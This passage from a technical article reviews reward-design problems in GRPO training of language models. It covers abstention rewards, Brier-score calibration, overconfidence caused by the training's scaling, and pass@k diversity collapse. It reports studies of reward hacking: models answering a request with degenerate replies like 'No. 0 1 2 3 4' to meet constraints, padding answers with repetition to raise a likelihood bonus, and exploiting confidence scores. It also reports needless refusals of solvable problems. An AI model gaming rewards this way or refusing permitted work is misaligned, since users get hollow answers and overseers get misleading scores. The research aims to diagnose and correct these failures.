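The unusual answers more often contained contradictions, wrong formulas or misread conditions. But more than a fifth of the most typical correct answers were also unsound.

The team's remedy, RoAR, adds a bonus for agreement to the reward of each correct answer:

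$$R_{\text{agree},i}=\frac{c_i}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}s(i,j).$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ is correct and 0 otherwise, and $s(i,j)$ measures how similar the chains of reasoning in answers $i$ and $j$ are in meaning and wording. The trainer can calculate this from the existing group without a second model to judge the steps.

In a blind check of 100 problems that every model in the comparison had solved, 18% of answers were unsound after training with RoAR, 32% after plain GRPO, and 37% after DRA-GRPO, which favours answers unlike the rest of their group.

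The effect on accuracy is less certain. In the main run, RoAR averaged 55.5% on five benchmarks and GRPO 49.5%, a gap of six points. Over three runs with different random seeds, the gap averaged only 1.7 points, and the average score varied by about two points from run to run. A 4-billion-parameter model gained 1.4 points.

Agreement is also an imperfect sign of soundness. RoAR compares each correct answer with the whole group, including wrong answers, so on a hard question it can favour a correct answer that shares the others' mistakes. When Son and colleagues compared correct answers only with each other, average accuracy was 3.3 points lower, but they ran this only once.

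### No credit for admitting doubt

A right-or-wrong score also encourages a model to guess when it should admit that it doesn't know. "I don't know" scores 0, the same as a wrong answer, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score. Guessing has the same advantage over leaving an answer unfinished.

Suppose instead that a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one $-c$ and a refusal $r$. If an answer would be right with probability $P$, answering is better than refusing when $P-c(1-P)>r$, or

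$$P>\frac{r+c}{1+c}.$$

| Score for a wrong answer | Score for "I don't know" | Answering pays when $P$ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0 | 0.3 | 30% |
| −1 | 0 | 50% |
| −1 | 0.3 | 65% |

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make the same argument about benchmarks in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Most benchmarks give no credit for admitting uncertainty, so developers who want high scores end up with models that guess. Kalai and colleagues propose changing how the main benchmarks are scored.

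Rewarding refusals can cause a different problem under GRPO. If one answer in a group is a refusal and the rest are wrong, the refusal gets as large an advantage as a single correct answer would in its place. If refusals spread to all eight answers, every advantage is zero and the model has stopped attempting the question, so it can no longer learn to solve the question.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search for information, tries to prevent this. It gives a larger reward for refusing questions that the model seldom solves, but lowers that reward when refusals become too common across a batch. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" can greatly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models.

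### Questions that have no answer

Some questions can't be answered because they leave out a necessary fact. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on about 40,000 competition problems and told them to reply "I don't know" when they did not know the answer. They used PPO, but the expected rewards would be the same under GRPO. After ordinary training, the models refused to answer at most 2% of unanswerable mathematics problems.

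The team then made 10% of the training problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a condition, and rewarded refusals only on those problems. The table shows results for training with and without these unanswerable problems.

| Model | Refusals, unanswerable maths | Refusals, unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 55% → 47% |
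| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 57% → 47% |

Three of the four models learned to refuse, and this behaviour carried over from mathematics to factual questions. Shi and colleagues call the loss of accuracy minimal. That is fair for MATH-500, where three models lost none, but the Qwen models lost 7 to 10 points on AMC.

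Part of the loss may come from refusals of solvable problems. If a model can't tell which problems are unanswerable, refusing earns an average reward of 0.1 and answering earns $0.9P$, so refusing earns more whenever $P$ is below about 11%. This alone would lower accuracy only slightly, since the model would rarely have solved those problems. Flawed training data may matter more. In a manual check, about 13% of the rewritten problems failed to meet the team's standard. Some were presumably still solvable, and training on them would reward needless refusals.

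Pressure to shorten reasoning can make a model guess on hard questions, but it does not always do so. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that a GRPO reward for less redundant reasoning made models better at declining to answer questions with missing information.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Instead of refusing, a model can give an answer and state how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, reward both parts. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $x$ is the stated confidence, their reward is

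$$R=c-(x-c)^2.$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error. For an answer with probability $P$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$P-P(1-x)^2-(1-P)x^2=P^2-(x-P)^2.$$

This is highest at $x=P$, so the model maximizes its reward by stating its confidence honestly. The reward is then $P^2$, which grows with $P$, so the model also gets the most reward by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

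Other scoring rules can reward a model more for being wrong on purpose than for guessing honestly. With a logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, an honest 50% guess has an expected reward of $0.5+\ln 0.5\approx-0.19$, while an answer that is certainly wrong, stated with zero confidence, gets 0. Damani and colleagues prove that a suitably bounded scoring rule avoids this problem. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) later showed that models exploit some confidence rewards on practical datasets.

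Damani and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often had too little information. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error, six other datasets |
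|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| With the Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the right-or-wrong reward, the calibration error matches the share of wrong answers, 37% on HotpotQA and 46% elsewhere. A model that reported near-certainty in every answer would produce these figures. Training improved calibration on HotpotQA only because the model was right more often, and worsened it on the other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed. The model was already very overconfident before training, and the reward gave it no incentive to become less so.

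The Brier score nearly eliminated the error on HotpotQA while lowering accuracy by less than one point. In separate training on mathematics, it reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10.

### Overconfidence caused by GRPO's scaling

GRPO can also make a model overconfident even when the reward favours honest predictions. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of events whose outcomes are partly random. If the model predicts $x$, the reward is $\ln x$ when the event happens and $\ln(1-x)$ when it doesn't. The model can't raise its reward by choosing an easier question, because it only states a probability.

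Suppose an event happens 80% of the time, and a group's predictions are all close to 0.8. When the event happens, a prediction that is 0.01 higher scores about 0.0125 higher. When it doesn't, the same prediction scores about 0.05 lower. The average gain, $0.8\times0.0125=0.01$, cancels the average loss, $0.2\times0.05=0.01$, so the predictions should stay where they are.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation removes this balance. Every prediction in a group is scored against the same outcome, so the division gives the advantages the same spread whether the event happened or not. A prediction one standard deviation above the group's average gets an advantage of about +1 when the event happens, which is 80% of the time, and about −1 when it doesn't. The average advantage is about +0.6, so GRPO keeps pushing the predictions upwards.

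In a simulation with 20 kinds of event, GRPO drove every predicted probability to the lowest or highest value allowed. Qwen3-4B was then trained to predict whether switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error was 0.29 with GRPO and 0.04 with a version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Accuracy was almost the same, at 67% and 68%, because it depends only on whether the prediction is above or below 50%.

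*AlphaBet* (2026), which trains models to forecast world events, also drops the division. It proves that with several possible outcomes, the distortion can make forecasts overconfident or too cautious, or shift probability from one outcome to another. The division may help or do no harm when a question has a fixed answer, but these results are a strong reason to remove it when the model predicts probabilities.

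### Following instructions without answering the request

Programs can also check instructions about an answer's form, such as a word limit or a required keyword, but a poor answer can pass such a check. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek V4 Pro for an explanation, and its answer scored 9.33 out of 10 for quality. When they also required exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which met the constraint but scored 2.

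The team used GRPO to train five models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on requests with one to five such constraints, and the reward was the share of constraints met. The models' average rate of meeting constraints on a separate benchmark rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, but the average quality of their answers, as scored by another language model, fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality fell by 1.26 points even on requests where the model had met the constraints before training, so the difficulty of meeting constraints does not fully explain the decline.

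To restore quality, the team tried a bonus based on likelihood. They gave the model from before training the request without the constraints and measured the probability it assigned to each token of the new answer. Answers that met at least one constraint received a bonus of $0.1\,e^{\bar\ell}$, where $\bar\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. The team reasoned that an answer that ignores the request should be improbable.

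The model learned to repeat itself instead. Once a phrase has appeared several times, its next repetition is easy to predict, so repetition raises the average. If 300 ordinary tokens average −1.5 and the model adds 1,200 repetitive ones averaging −0.1, the average rises to −0.38. The table shows the results for the smallest model.

| Training of Qwen3-1.7B | Constraints met | Quality (1–10) | Average length (tokens) |
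|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Constraint reward only | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 |
| With the likelihood bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | 550 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.0% | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.7% | 3.51 | 780 |

The reported rise in $\bar\ell$, from −1.50 to −0.68, would increase the bonus by only about 0.03, but a difference that small can still determine the advantages when all the answers in a group meet the same number of constraints.

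CALIF, the team's final method, rewards likelihood only within a range. The lower bound is the average log-probability of an answer that the original model wrote to the request with its constraints. The upper bound is the average log-probability of an answer that the same model wrote to the request without the constraints. An answer within the range gets the constraint reward plus a fixed bonus of 0.1, an answer below it gets only the constraint reward, and an answer above it gets no reward. As the table shows, removing the lower bound brings back very short answers, and removing the upper bound lets answers grow.

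Across the five models, CALIF raised the share of constraints met to 34.6%, less than half the gain from the plain reward, and kept average quality at 4.59. A stronger KL penalty was a worse compromise. On the smallest model, a penalty strong enough to preserve quality raised the share of constraints met only slightly, to 23.0%. CALIF also improved 40 of 45 results on three other instruction-following benchmarks, compared with 14 for the plain reward, so its advantage does not depend only on one judge's quality scores.

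### Does training only make known solutions likelier?

A correct answer also earns the same reward whether it uses the model's most common method or a rare one. Training can therefore raise accuracy on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems that the model solves at least once in many attempts. Pass@$k$ measures the second effect. For a problem with success rate $P$, it equals $1-(1-P)^k$, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct.

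Suppose training raises the success rate on one problem from 40% to 90% but lowers it on another from 2% to 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 21% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 61%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, coding and tasks with images. The trained models did better at small $k$, but their base models overtook them as $k$ grew. On Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead of its trained version at $k=128$. The base models also assigned high probability to the trained models' reasoning. Yue and colleagues conclude that current training makes a model more likely to sample solutions it could already produce, but does not teach it new ones.

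Lucky guesses could inflate pass@$k$ in mathematics, so the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard questions. Of the 25 such GSM8K questions that the base model solved, it had found at least one sound solution to 24. For the trained model, it was 23 of 25. Guessing therefore seems unlikely to explain the result on GSM8K, and even less likely to do so in coding, where a program must pass every test.

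Tang and colleagues measured pass@1024 while training Ant Group's models and found that it rose at first and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They infer that the model first discovers new solutions during training and then learns to use them more reliably. This contradicts the claim that training never extends what a model can solve, at least at $k=1024$. But some of the early rise in pass@1024 may have come from the model learning the required answer format.

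The disagreement partly depends on what counts as a solution the model already had. A model that solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts has a pass@1024 of about 1%. If training raises its success rate to 1%, pass@1024 rises to almost 100%. One could say that the model learned to solve the problem or that a solution it already had became more likely. Tang and colleagues describe the new abilities as dormant in the base model, and they doubt that reinforcement learning can supply mathematical ideas missing from pretraining.

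### How continued training reduces variety

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, offer an explanation that fits both results. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH for 20 passes through the data, sampling eight answers per question. Between the fifth and last passes, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

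They argue that if the model answers a question correctly even once in eight attempts, it is already almost certain to solve it at least once in 256. More training on that question can't raise pass@256 much, but keeps concentrating probability on the methods that the model samples most often. Because all questions share the same parameters, this can make the model less likely to use methods that other questions need.

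Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, but more changed from solvable to unsolved. Some of the changes in both directions are due to chance, since a model that solves a problem 0.2% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts. Stronger evidence comes from a second experiment, in which the team trained only on questions with eight wrong answers out of eight and pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. These groups still provided a gradient because the team scored wrong answers −1 without subtracting the group's mean, an approach much like the fixed reference point used by Nie and colleagues.

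Bayesian Boundary Gating weights each question by how much further training is likely to raise pass@$k$. With the reported settings, the weight is 6.0 for a question with no correct answers out of eight, 2.1 for one, 0.7 for two and 0.2 for three, and the trainer skips questions with four or more.

| Model | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
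| Before training | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| Boundary gating | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

Gating preserved pass@256 but scored one or two points lower than GRPO on pass@1. Its ten-point gain over the base model on AIME amounts to three problems out of 30. Gating also reduced the weight of positive rewards, so it differs from GRPO in more than the choice of questions. Stopping training early is a simpler way to preserve variety, but it also lowers pass@1 somewhat.

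Whether the trade is worth it depends on how people use the model. Higher pass@1 helps someone who takes the first answer, but a user who can check many attempts, for example by running code against tests, may do better with higher pass@256. The DRA-GRPO results suggest that more variety can also mean more unsound reasoning.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) avoided the trade-off between pass@1 and pass@256 by giving the model guidance from a teacher on problems at or beyond the limit of what it could solve in many attempts, and then applying reinforcement learning. Both scores rose for models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. This is consistent with the finding by Yue and colleagues that imitating a stronger model can extend the range of problems a model solves, even where reinforcement learning alone does not.
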